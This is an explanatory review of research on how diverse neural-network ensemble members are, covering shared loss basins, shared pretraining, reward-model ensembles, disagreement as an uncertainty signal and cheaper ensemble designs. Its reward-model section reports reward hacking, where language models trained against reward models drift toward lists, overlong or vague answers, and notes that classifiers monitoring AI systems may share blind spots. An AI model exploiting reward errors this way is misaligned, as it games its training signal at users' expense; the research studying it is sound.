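A single basin can contain an ensemble nearly as accurate as a deep ensemble, but ordinary training within the basin did not produce one. The experiment is weaker evidence that the confined members became as diverse as separate runs. A more direct control would train the copies to imitate networks from their own basin. If that helped just as much, the improvement would not require knowledge from outside the basin.

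The method has no practical use as it stands, because it requires a finished deep ensemble. It also worked less well for vision transformers, which Lion and colleagues trained from scratch. The table shows how much of the gain from separate runs each ensemble confined to one region recovered.

| Network and task | Branched runs | Branched runs with imitation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 82% | 102% |
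| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 53% | 87% |
| ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 60% | 97% |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 69% | 79% |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 58% | 76% |
| Transformer, Tiny ImageNet | 46% | 79% |

On Tiny ImageNet, the ensemble of transformers with imitation reached 42.3% accuracy, compared with 44.1% for the ensemble from separate runs. A single transformer reached about 36%, so these networks are much less accurate than the large pretrained transformers in common use.

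### The basin or the shared training?

Branched runs lie in one basin and share the start of their training, and either could limit their diversity. The formula of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues depends only on the shared training. Lion and colleagues' ResNets shared 9% of their training on CIFAR-10, 21% on CIFAR-100 and 23% on Tiny ImageNet. For these shares, the formula gives losses of 29%, 43% and 45% of the ensemble gain. The actual losses, comparing each ensemble with its own average member, were 28%, 49% and 46%.

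The match is surprisingly close, since the formula describes the loss of small language models and these results measure the accuracy of image classifiers. Some of the match may be luck. The transformers lost between 8 and 19 points more than the formula gives. Still, the formula describes a smooth decline, and there is already some shortfall when runs split after only 0.5% of training. If diversity depended mainly on reaching another basin, the decline would probably be sharper around the point where the barrier disappears. Four splits are too few to rule out such a drop.

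Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, provide evidence for the usual view. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights on different parts of a dataset, and counted how often both copies gave the same wrong answer. Copies in the same basin shared mistakes more often than copies in different basins. But copies tended to end in the same basin when the learning rate was small or the batches were large, and these settings also keep two runs close together throughout training. The shared mistakes could therefore come from that closeness rather than from sharing a basin. They also found simple networks with no barrier between them even though their weights pointed in almost unrelated directions, and deep networks with a barrier between them even though their weights were very similar.

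Very wide networks separate the two explanations best. Ito and colleagues' pairs came from separate runs that shared no training, yet they ended up in nearly one basin by their own definition. Each pair is a deep ensemble of two, so its members are as diverse as separate seeds make them, whatever the loss on the line between them. For these networks at least, being in one basin cannot be what makes the checkpoints of a single run alike. The more likely cause is that each checkpoint starts from the one before it and inherits most of what it learned.

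Rewarding members for being different does not easily undo this inheritance. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried such a reward on their language models, disagreement increased at every model size, but the individual members got worse, which cancelled most of the extra gain.

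## How diverse are members that share a pretrained model?

Few developers now train a network from random weights. Instead, they take a network pretrained on a large general dataset, usually replace its output layer with a new one, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller dataset for their own task. Five copies fine-tuned with different seeds are therefore very short branches from one shared checkpoint. The seed sets only the starting weights of the new output layer, the order of the fine-tuning data, and any dropout or random changes to the inputs. It therefore controls less of the final network, as in Jain and Bates's two tasks with pretrained models.

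Members as diverse as those of a true deep ensemble would each need their own pretraining, which is by far the most expensive stage.

### One pretrained image classifier or five

In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) measured what ensembles of 50-layer ResNets lose when their members share a pretrained network. They took five networks pretrained separately on ImageNet and fine-tuned each one several times on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SUN-397, a set of scene photographs. Some ensembles of five used fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network, and others used a different pretrained network for each member. They ran the comparison with supervised pretraining, which uses the ImageNet labels, and with self-supervised pretraining, which uses only the images.

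On CIFAR-100 after self-supervised pretraining, a single fine-tuned network was 85.96% accurate. An ensemble of five networks fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint reached 87.33%, and an ensemble of five separately pretrained networks reached 88.10%. Sharing a checkpoint therefore kept 64% of the gain from ensembling, compared with half under supervised pretraining. With self-supervised pretraining, two networks from the same checkpoint disagreed on roughly 9% of test images, and two from different checkpoints disagreed on about 11%.

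These losses are smaller than the branching results suggest. The self-supervised networks had passed through ImageNet's 1.28 million images 1,000 times, and fine-tuning added 25 passes through about 50,000 images, or a thousandth as much training. For copies that share 99.9% of their training, the formula of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues predicts a loss of 86% of the ensemble gain, but the actual loss was 36%. The formula comes from language models that continued training on the same kind of text after they separated. Fine-tuning gives the copies a new task, a new output layer and a new, fairly high learning rate, which move them further apart than more of the same training would.

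### Snapshot cycles during fine-tuning

Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network normally end in the same loss basin, which Sadrtdinov and colleagues confirmed by interpolating between the copies' weights. They then tried to increase diversity with snapshot cycles. They fine-tuned the first network normally, then raised and lowered the learning rate again to produce each further member. They also varied how high the learning rate rose and how long each cycle lasted.

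The table shows three of these settings for CIFAR-100 after self-supervised pretraining, along with the two ordinary ensembles and a variant called StarSSE. Relative disagreement is the disagreement between two members divided by the error rate of the worse one.

| Five-member ensemble | Average member | Relative disagreement | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles with a low peak learning rate | 85.87% | 0.47 | 86.57% |
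| Best cycles | 85.27% | 0.72 | 87.11% |
| Long cycles with a high peak | 82.52% | 0.81 | 85.60% |
| StarSSE, best settings | 85.79% | 0.72 | 87.63% |
| Separate fine-tuning, one pretrained network | 85.96% | 0.66 | 87.33% |
| Separate fine-tuning, five pretrained networks | 85.96% | 0.80 | 88.10% |

The long, high cycles took the network out of the pretrained basin, and accuracy dropped along the straight line back to the first member. The snapshots disagreed as much as separately pretrained networks do, but they were 3.4 points less accurate than an ordinary fine-tuned network, and the ensemble of all five did worse than one such network. Test accuracy fell with every cycle, while accuracy on the training images rose or stayed at its maximum. Sadrtdinov and colleagues conclude that the networks overfitted the small target dataset and lost the benefit of pretraining.

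Cycles that cross barriers worked well for Huang and colleagues, who trained from scratch, because each new basin was about as good as the last. After pretraining, the first basin reflects what the network learned from a million images, while a network that leaves it has only the 50,000 target images to learn from. Separately pretrained networks make the best ensemble, so being in another basin is not harmful in itself. Sadrtdinov and colleagues leave open whether a better search could find good networks outside the basin. When they added a penalty for moving away from the first fine-tuned network, the long cycles recovered to 87.26%, though they chose its strength on the test set.

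StarSSE avoids the gradual drift by starting every later member from the first fine-tuned network instead of the previous snapshot, so the members surround the first one like the points of a star. On CIFAR-100 and SUN-397, it closed between 39% and 81% of the gap between sharing one pretrained network and using five pretrained networks. On CIFAR-10 after supervised pretraining, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning with five seeds (97.39% against 97.52%).

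Both cyclic methods also beat separate fine-tuning runs when CLIP, a larger model pretrained on pairs of images and text, was fine-tuned on ImageNet. That test did not include an ensemble of separately pretrained networks, because pretraining several CLIP models would have taken too much compute. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-100 images, however, fine-tuning with different seeds was more robust than either cyclic method. The cyclic members disagreed at least as much, but each was less accurate on the corrupted images.

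### Reward models and the suspicion about pretraining

Language-model training offers a harder test, because there the members' shared mistakes can do damage. A reward model is a language model whose output layer produces a single score for an answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers for which a person has picked the better one. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the model's probability that a person prefers the first is

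1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

so scores of 2 and 1 mean a 73% chance. Developers then use the scores to improve another language model. They can draw n answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is best-of-n sampling, or they can use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Either way, the process searches for whatever the reward model scores highly, including its errors. Past some point the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. An ensemble should help if an answer that one reward model overrates gets a low score from the others.

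Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, were among the first to test ensembles whose members share a pretrained language model. They fine-tuned copies of one model to judge summaries, giving each copy a new output layer and its own random half of the human comparisons. Collecting human judgements where the copies disagreed most worked no better than choosing comparisons at random, which suggests that their disagreement was a poor guide to which comparisons would improve them most.

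To find out why, they replaced the human judgements with labels from a model whose probabilities they knew. The rank correlation between each prediction's error and the spread among the members was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Leaving out the random halving made no significant difference.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretraining was the cause. They pointed to earlier work in which reward ensembles trained from scratch had sped up learning on about three quarters of a set of robotics and Atari tasks. But they could not test this explanation, because they studied a single task and had no separately pretrained models to compare with.

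### Ensembles against over-optimisation

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, got much better results with members that also shared their pretraining. They built five reward models on one pretrained language model. All five trained on the full data and differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. A larger reward model with 7 billion weights replaced the human judges, both to label the training pairs and to grade the results. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

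They combined the five scores in three ways, using the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose a good answer gets 1.5 from every member, and a bad one gets 5 from one member and 1 from the other four. The bad answer ranks higher by the mean, which is 1.8. It ranks lower by the two more cautious rules, because its lowest score is 1 and its mean minus half its variance is 1.8 − 1.28 = 0.52. But if all five members give the bad answer 5, it ranks higher by all three rules, because its lowest score is 5 and its variance is zero.

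In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final result over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and by 70% to 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty on moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, which significantly reduced performance. Four or five members were enough, and the fifth usually added little.

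The set-up favours ensembles in one respect, because it treats the large reward model's scores as correct. If that model overrates long answers, smaller models that learn to do the same are not counted as wrong. If human judgments were the standard, this would be an error that all the members share.

### Pretraining seeds against fine-tuning seeds

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion on human preference data. They pretrained T5, a language model, from scratch with five seeds at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights). They then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five seeds, giving 25 reward models per size and task. One kind of ensemble combined five reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model with different seeds, and the other combined five reward models with different pretraining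 seeds.

A reward model's predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores, so one model can score every answer to a question 10 points higher than another model does and still make the same predictions. The median or lowest score across the models would then be meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

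The 25 models performed similarly on held-out pairs like those in the training data. At the largest size, they picked the better summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more when choosing among many new answers. Given 64 summaries of the same post, two of the largest models chose the same best summary 26% of the time if their pretraining seeds differed and 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining, compared with under 2% by chance. Among the smallest models, the figures were 30% and 59%, so fine-tuning seeds produced relatively more disagreement as the models grew.

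On average, one of the largest reward models gave a score of 2.88 to the summary it ranked highest out of 64. Models with the same pretraining gave that summary 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave it 2.35. If the lowest figure is the best estimate of the three, the scores from models with the same pretraining corrected less than half of the overestimate.

The next table shows how often the answer chosen by best-of-n sampling beat one from the original language model, as judged by a larger reward model. The ensembles average their members' scores. Best-of-n sampling chose from 64 candidate answers for the summaries and 32 for the assistant dialogues.

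| Task and size of reward model | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles built from different fine-tuning seeds achieved 38% to 43% of the gain from ensembles built from different pretraining seeds on summaries, and 52% to 70% on dialogue. The judge had been trained on the same human preferences as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the 3B models with PaLM 2 as the judge, a language model that had not been trained on those preferences. Both kinds of ensemble still beat single reward models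 on both tasks. Pretraining-seed ensembles remained significantly better than fine-tuning-seed ensembles on summaries, but the difference on dialogue was no longer significant.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model more than best-of-n sampling does, and with reinforcement learning the choice of seeds mattered most for small reward models. The table shows the judge's average score on the dialogue task with 220M reward models. A smaller penalty lets the language model move further from its starting point.

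| Penalty weight | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With the strongest penalty, the single reward model, the fine-tuning ensemble and the pretraining ensemble score almost the same. As the penalty weakens, the single model fails first and the fine-tuning ensemble next, while the pretraining ensemble loses about a third of its best score. With 3B reward models and a penalty of 0.01, the single model scored 2.25, the fine-tuning ensemble 2.56 and the pretraining ensemble 2.65, so the fine-tuning seeds gave most of the gain.

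Each pretraining seed changed both the starting weights and the sample of text, because T5's pretraining ended before it had gone through the whole text collection once. The experiment can't separate these two effects. It also dates from 2023, and its largest reward model is small by current standards. The rising share of disagreement from fine-tuning seeds suggests that the gap might narrow in larger models, but three sizes are too few to extrapolate from. Repeating the test now takes less compute, because Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models, and the *PolyPythias* models also differ in their pretraining seeds.

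### Errors that every member shares

Even separately pretrained reward models make many of the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the answers in ways that the human preferences did not reflect, and that the changes were the same with an ensemble of reward models pretrained from different seeds as with its individual members.

In the dialogue preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were lists, as they were after training against three of the five members alone. Summaries of posts became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, and training exaggerated this preference. On a third task, where the score measured only whether a summary agreed with its source, summaries became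 shorter and left out numbers, since vague summaries contain fewer claims that could be wrong. Ensembling helped little there, and the type of seed made hardly any difference.

Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles show uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but not far from the training data. Reinforcement learning pushes answers into regions where all the members extrapolate the same way. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version. If the members' errors are independent and average out to zero, then as the ensemble grows, the resulting language model converges to the one that the true reward would produce. If the members share a bias, it converges to the one that the biased average reward would produce. Bias and correlation limit any average in the same way, except that here training pushes the language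 model toward the answers where the members share errors.

The same reasoning should apply when developers fine-tune several classifiers from one pretrained model to monitor an AI system for harmful behaviour, and treat the classifiers' agreement as reassurance. None of the experiments above tested such classifiers, so how much their errors overlap is an open question.

### Cheaper members

Some methods share even more than the pretraining. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one reward model with three output layers that each produce a score. In reinforcement learning, this reached about the same true reward as three full reward models, and it needed one pass through the training data, compared with three for each separate model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ten output layers on a 2-billion-weight Gemma model, nine of which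 are added only after part of the reward training. Ten separate models would take up about 90 gigabytes. The shared version produces all ten scores in one pass through the model. However, matching an ensemble of fine-tuning seeds is a modest standard, because pretraining seeds gave about twice the gain on Eisenstein and colleagues' summarization task.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) gives each member slightly more weights of its own. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to each large weight matrix, formed as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an addition of rank 8 has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the original 16.8 million, so five members need little more storage than one. Zhai and colleagues built reward ensembles from such additions in 2023 and penalised answers on which the members disagreed. Eisenstein and colleagues point out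 that these methods apply only to fine-tuning ensembles. LoRA members share the same frozen pretrained weights, so they can't differ in what they learned during pretraining. A comparison on the same reward data could settle whether the small additions also make them less diverse than fully fine-tuned copies.

The ImageNet ensemble in *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), shows how standard a shared starting point has become. It consists of ten copies of one pretrained ResNet-50 that differ only through the randomness of training. The ensemble still did better than a single network. When predictions on the most uncertain images were withheld, accuracy averaged over all rejection rates was 0.935 for the ensemble and 0.927 for the single network. The chance that an image of an unfamiliar kind received a higher uncertainty score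 than a familiar one was 0.820 for the ensemble and 0.779 for the single network. The benchmark doesn't include an ensemble of separately pretrained networks, so these figures don't show how much diversity was lost by sharing a pretrained model.

The versions that need less compute did worse than the single network on both measures. A "subensemble", which trains ten output layers on top of one frozen network, scored 0.902 and 0.733. BatchEnsemble, which shares one set of weights and rescales it slightly for each member, scored 0.912 and 0.761. On CIFAR-10, the subensemble's members disagreed more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones only 49.8% of the time, which is about chance. This is expected, because an output layer trained alone is a linear model and comes out nearly the same for every seed.

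## How far can disagreement be trusted as a cheap measure of uncertainty?

People can compute disagreement without knowing the right answers, so they use it to send doubtful cases to a human expert, to flag inputs unlike the training data, and to choose which examples to label next, on the theory that labels help most where the ensemble's members disagree. All three uses need only a ranking of inputs from least to most doubtful.

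### When every member is wrong

The ranking fails on errors that all the members share. Suppose five networks learn to identify edible mushrooms from photographs, and the person who labelled the training data marked every photograph of one poisonous species as edible. The table shows the probability that each network assigns to "edible" for two new photographs.

| Photograph | Five networks | Average | Mutual information |
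|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous species, mislabelled in training | 0.97, 0.96, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.002 |
| Edible species, blurred | 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.050 |

An expert who reviewed the photographs in order of ensemble disagreement would see the blurred mushroom, which the ensemble classified correctly, before the poisonous one, which it got wrong. A hundred networks trained on the same labels would do no better. Bagging would help only if the error came from very few mislabelled photographs. About 37% of bootstrap samples omit any given photograph, so if one photograph caused the error, the members trained without it might disagree with the rest. If several hundred caused it, every sample would contain many of them.

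In *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025) measured how many large errors a ranking by disagreement catches. Their networks predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms, which otherwise takes a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. That calculation could be reserved for the arrangements on which the networks disagree most. They trained ensembles of five small networks on titanium dioxide structures and on small organic molecules. They then took the quarter of test predictions with the most disagreement and counted how many were also in the quarter with the largest errors. A random ranking would catch 25% of these errors on average.

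| Training data | Overlap | Rank correlation of disagreement and error |
|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide, all training data | 42% | 0.30 |
| Titanium dioxide, a fifth of the data | 55% | 0.45 |
| Organic molecules | 53% | 0.44 |

Disagreement is clearly better than chance at identifying the worst errors, but between 45% and 58% of the worst quarter of errors fell outside the quarter of cases that a user would check.

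### One larger network instead of several

If disagreement adds information that a single network lacks, it should rise on unfamiliar data by more than the members' own doubt would lead one to expect. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this. They measured the doubt in a prediction as 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities, which is 0 for a certain answer and 0.5 for a fifty-fifty one. For this measure, an exact identity holds:

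doubt in the average prediction = average doubt of the members + variance between the members

If two networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and "dog" is the only other class, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.42, measured as one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. These average 0.30. The networks' average prediction of 0.8 has an uncertainty of 0.32, and the difference of 0.02 is the variance of their predictions, summed over both classes.

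Abe and colleagues trained ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five seeds each. They compared the variance in the members' predictions on ordinary test images and on shifted ones, which included newly collected test sets, pictures of the same classes from another source, and artificially corrupted images. As in earlier work, the variance was higher on the shifted images. But when the members' average uncertainty was the same, ordinary and shifted images had almost the same variance. The variance rose because each member was less sure, which is already visible in a single network's probabilities.

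Abe and colleagues then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. These improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones, about as high as expected between two equally good ensembles. So averaging and widening mostly help on the same images. On this evidence, a larger network would also do better on images with high variance.

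The last test was of robustness. A single network's accuracy on shifted images closely follows its accuracy on ordinary ones, so a method adds robustness of its own only if it beats that trend. Abe and colleagues compared the ensembles with 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. The ensembles fell on the same trend as the single networks, and the coefficients of the two trend lines differed by at most 1%. The result held when the researchers scored predicted probabilities instead of accuracy, and when they mixed different designs in one ensemble.

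Ensembles still improve on their own members, and training one network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. But the results undercut the idea that disagreement is a separate signal of epistemic uncertainty. When Abe and colleagues used exact Bayesian inference on a simple problem, the variance did rise on unfamiliar data even after they controlled for noise, so deep ensembles fall short of the Bayesian ideal in this respect.

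Abe and colleagues' shifted images all showed classes that the networks had trained on. Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, tested unfamiliar objects by training simple networks on handwritten digits and checking how often a picture of clothing received a higher uncertainty score than a digit. Disagreement among ten networks ranked the clothing higher 84.0% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the entropy of a single network sixteen times as wide and 84.5% for the entropy of the ten networks' average prediction. These differences are tiny, but they are consistent with Abe and colleagues' results and suggest that the entropy of the average prediction is at least as good a score as disagreement alone.

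### Disagreement shrinks in wider networks

How much the members disagree also depends on their size. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on the digits at several widths and measured their mutual information. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which disagreement ranked clothing above a digit.

| Width | Accuracy on digits | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | Clothing ranked higher |
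|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 97.97% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 82.4% |
| ×4 | 98.59% | 0.023 | 0.192 | 84.0% |
| ×32 | 98.66% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 84.7% |
| ×128 | 98.50% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 84.8% |

With wider networks, disagreement about clothing halved, although none of the networks had trained on clothing. The ranking still improved slightly, because disagreement about digits fell by three quarters. Switching to wider networks would therefore not hurt a user who reviews the most doubtful 5% of inputs, but a user who flags every input above a fixed level of disagreement would miss more clothing. The ranking can also get worse, as in similar experiments on CIFAR-10 by Fellaji and Pennerath, cited by Kirsch, in which larger networks became significantly worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

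Kirsch suggests that a wide network behaves like an ensemble, because its layers sum over many units much as an ensemble averages its members. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, whose members agree more because averaging has already removed part of their seed noise. Kirsch showed the effect directly by training 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and grouping them into 12 pairs, eight groups of three and so on up to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, disagreement between their averages shrank and became slightly worse at separating CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers. The total disagreement among the 24 networks was unchanged, but more of it was within the groups, where comparing group averages can't detect it.

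Kirsch looked for such a hidden ensemble by training ten masks on one network from the ×64 ensemble. Each mask switches off some of the network's rows and columns of weights, and the training rewarded masks for differing from one another and for keeping the loss low. On clothing, the ten sub-networks had a mutual information of 0.086, compared with 0.114 for ten separate networks of the full width. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, as Kirsch acknowledges. Because the training rewarded different masks, it may have created some of the disagreement. The sub-networks were also slightly worse than the original network at separating clothing from digits.

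Kirsch also connects the shrinkage in disagreement to the theory of infinitely wide networks, where, according to Kirsch, every seed ends at the same function. This conflicts with Huang, Lam and Zhang's formula for extremely wide networks, in which seeds still disagree far from the training data unless their predictions before training are close to zero. So width alone probably doesn't push disagreement to zero on unfamiliar inputs. In the language models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained, disagreement fell slowly as the models got larger.

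### Long training with a shared network

Disagreement can disappear much faster when the members share most of a network. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, put 100 output layers on one shared network and tracked the variance between their predictions. On CIFAR-10, the variance was high at first but fell almost to zero as training continued, so the 100 members ended up making nearly identical predictions. This didn't happen in every experiment.

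The 100 layers probably come to agree with longer training because they all learn the same labels from the same shared features. Gillis and colleagues did not test separately trained networks, and longer training does not necessarily make those agree. When Kim and colleagues retuned language models for ensembling, the models trained for longer and became more diverse.

Gillis and colleagues propose a score that makes a collapse easy to notice. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average probabilities of the two most likely classes, and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations of those probabilities between members. The uncertainty is

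1 − μ₁ × (1 − e^(−(μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₁ + σ₂)))

Suppose the averages are 0.6 and 0.3. The uncertainty is 0.76 if both standard deviations are 0.3, and 0.43 if both are 0.05. If the members agree completely, it is 0.40, which is 1 minus the top probability, a score that any single network provides. The formula can be used to detect that an ensemble has lost its diversity, but it doesn't correct the problem.

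### From a ranking to a range

Some users, such as wind turbine operators, need more than a ranking. They need a range of wind speeds that contains the true speed with the stated probability. *Aggregating Distribution Forecasts from Deep Ensembles* (Schulz, Köhler and Lerch, 2026) explains that whether disagreement widens that range depends on how the members are combined.

Suppose two members forecast bell-shaped distributions with means of 7 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging their probabilities gives a distribution with two peaks and a mean of 8.5. Its standard deviation is √(1 + 1.5²), or about 1.8, because the members' disagreement adds to the uncertainty. Averaging their quantiles, the values below which a given share of outcomes should fall, instead gives a single bell curve with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, so the disagreement adds no uncertainty.

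Schulz and colleagues compared the two methods on 12 datasets and seven ways of building an ensemble, including separate seeds, bagging and BatchEnsemble. Averaging probabilities widens the forecast, so it worked best when the members were overconfident and did worse when they were already well calibrated or too cautious. Most of the benefit of adding members came from the first ten. The gain from combining members generally grew with the spread between their forecasts, but it vanished in the few cases where the spread was very large.

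### Several members inside one network

Two designs from 2020 reduce the cost of separate networks by placing several members inside one network.

BatchEnsemble keeps one shared weight matrix W in each layer and gives every member two short lists of numbers, r and s. In a given member, the weight from input i to output j is

W_ij × r_i × s_j

If W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a member has r = (1, −1) and s = (1, −1), that member's matrix has rows (1, −2) and (−3, 4). A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million shared weights. Each member adds 2,000 numbers, so eight members need 1.6% more memory.

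MIMO (multi-input multi-output) takes several images at once and has a separate output layer for each. The images are unrelated during training, so the network has to process them separately and tends to divide into sub-networks. It has enough capacity for this because trained networks can often lose 70% to 80% of their connections without becoming less accurate. To make a prediction, the user feeds in several copies of the same image and averages the outputs. Three or four sub-networks usually work best, because with more, each has too little capacity.

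*Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles for Industrial Image Classification* (Thuy and Benoit, 2024) compared these designs with separate networks and snapshots, using a small network trained on 5,100 computer-generated images of five industrial parts. The table gives the compute each method needs as a multiple of what one network needs. The paper did not test cross-validation, so its row is calculated for eight folds, assuming that training time is proportional to the number of examples.

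| Method | Training | Memory | Prediction | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 97.72% | 0.105 |
| Eight separate networks | 8 | 8 | 8 | 98.53% | 0.044 |
| Eight snapshots | 1 | 8 | 8 | 97.15% | 0.105 |
| Eight-fold cross-validation | 7 | 8 | 8 | not tested | not tested |
| BatchEnsemble, eight members | 1.85 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 98.65% | 0.050 |
| MIMO, three members | 1.5 | about 1 | 1.15 | 96.63% | 0.106 |

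A cross-validation ensemble needs no extra training if a team has already trained the fold models to tune its settings, but in the medical comparison by Kirscher and colleagues it was less well calibrated than a deep ensemble.

BatchEnsemble matched the separate networks while using a small fraction of the computing resources, but the snapshots and MIMO were less accurate than a single network. Thuy and Benoit then added 3,000 images of ten parts that the networks had never trained on, counted every answer about them as wrong, and withheld the most uncertain predictions. Among the predictions with very low uncertainty, 45% were right for the single network and 65% for the separate networks. BatchEnsemble did better than the separate networks, and the snapshots did worse. About a third of the separate networks' most confident answers were still wrong, presumably because all eight members had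 mistaken a new part for one they knew.

The result for BatchEnsemble is encouraging but hard to extend to large networks. BatchEnsemble still processes eight copies of every image. The test network had only about 81,000 weights, so the graphics processor probably had enough spare capacity to handle the copies in parallel. A network that already uses its processor's full capacity would take closer to eight times as long. The accuracy may not carry over either, since BatchEnsemble did worse than a single network in the ImageNet results from *probly*.

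The snapshots were also at a disadvantage because Thuy and Benoit averaged all eight, including the earliest ones, which differed strongly from the rest. Huang and colleagues advise using only the latest. The single network was no larger than one ensemble member, so the experiment didn't test whether a larger network would have matched the ensemble, as Abe and colleagues would predict.

### Ten networks or a hundred passes?

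Other methods train one network and create the members only at prediction time. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching off random parts of the network during prediction. A variational Bayesian network learns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight and draws new weights for each prediction.

A hundred passes through such a network are easy to produce, and using more passes gives a more precise estimate of the spread. For roughly bell-shaped predictions, a standard deviation estimated from ten values is typically off by about 24%, and one estimated from 100 values by about 7%. But the passes all come from one training run, so they only show the spread around one solution, which Fort and colleagues found to be narrower than the spread between separate runs.

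Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, compared ten separately trained networks with 100 passes of each single-run method. For one task, the models learned from human RNA to predict which proteins bind to a stretch of RNA, and were then also run on eight coronavirus genomes. A viral sequence received a higher uncertainty score than a human one 84% of the time with the ten networks, 87% with the Bayesian network and 89% with dropout. So on this task, separate training did not make unfamiliar sequences easier to detect than the single-run methods did.

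In data on blood-forming cells, Saran and colleagues also cut the training examples of one cell type from 2,673 to 587 and measured the uncertainty of predictions of that type. The typical standard deviation rose about 50-fold for the Bayesian network and roughly doubled for the ten networks. It stayed the same with dropout, because dropout's predictions were highly uncertain for every cell, even though about 98% of them were correct.

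Saran and colleagues made the classes in the RNA data unequal by adding examples of two proteins and leaving the third, QKI, almost unchanged. The Bayesian network and dropout became less certain when they predicted QKI, but the ensemble of ten networks became more certain about all three proteins. Saran and colleagues count this against the ensemble, but a large change in an uncertainty score isn't necessarily an accurate one. The training set had become almost five times as big without losing any QKI examples, so greater confidence is not obviously a mistake.

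The ensemble was the easiest method to use. Its accuracy varied by less than 0.03 between repeated experiments, and its ranking of inputs was stable with five or more members. The Bayesian network failed to reach comparable accuracy in some runs and needed a learning rate search.

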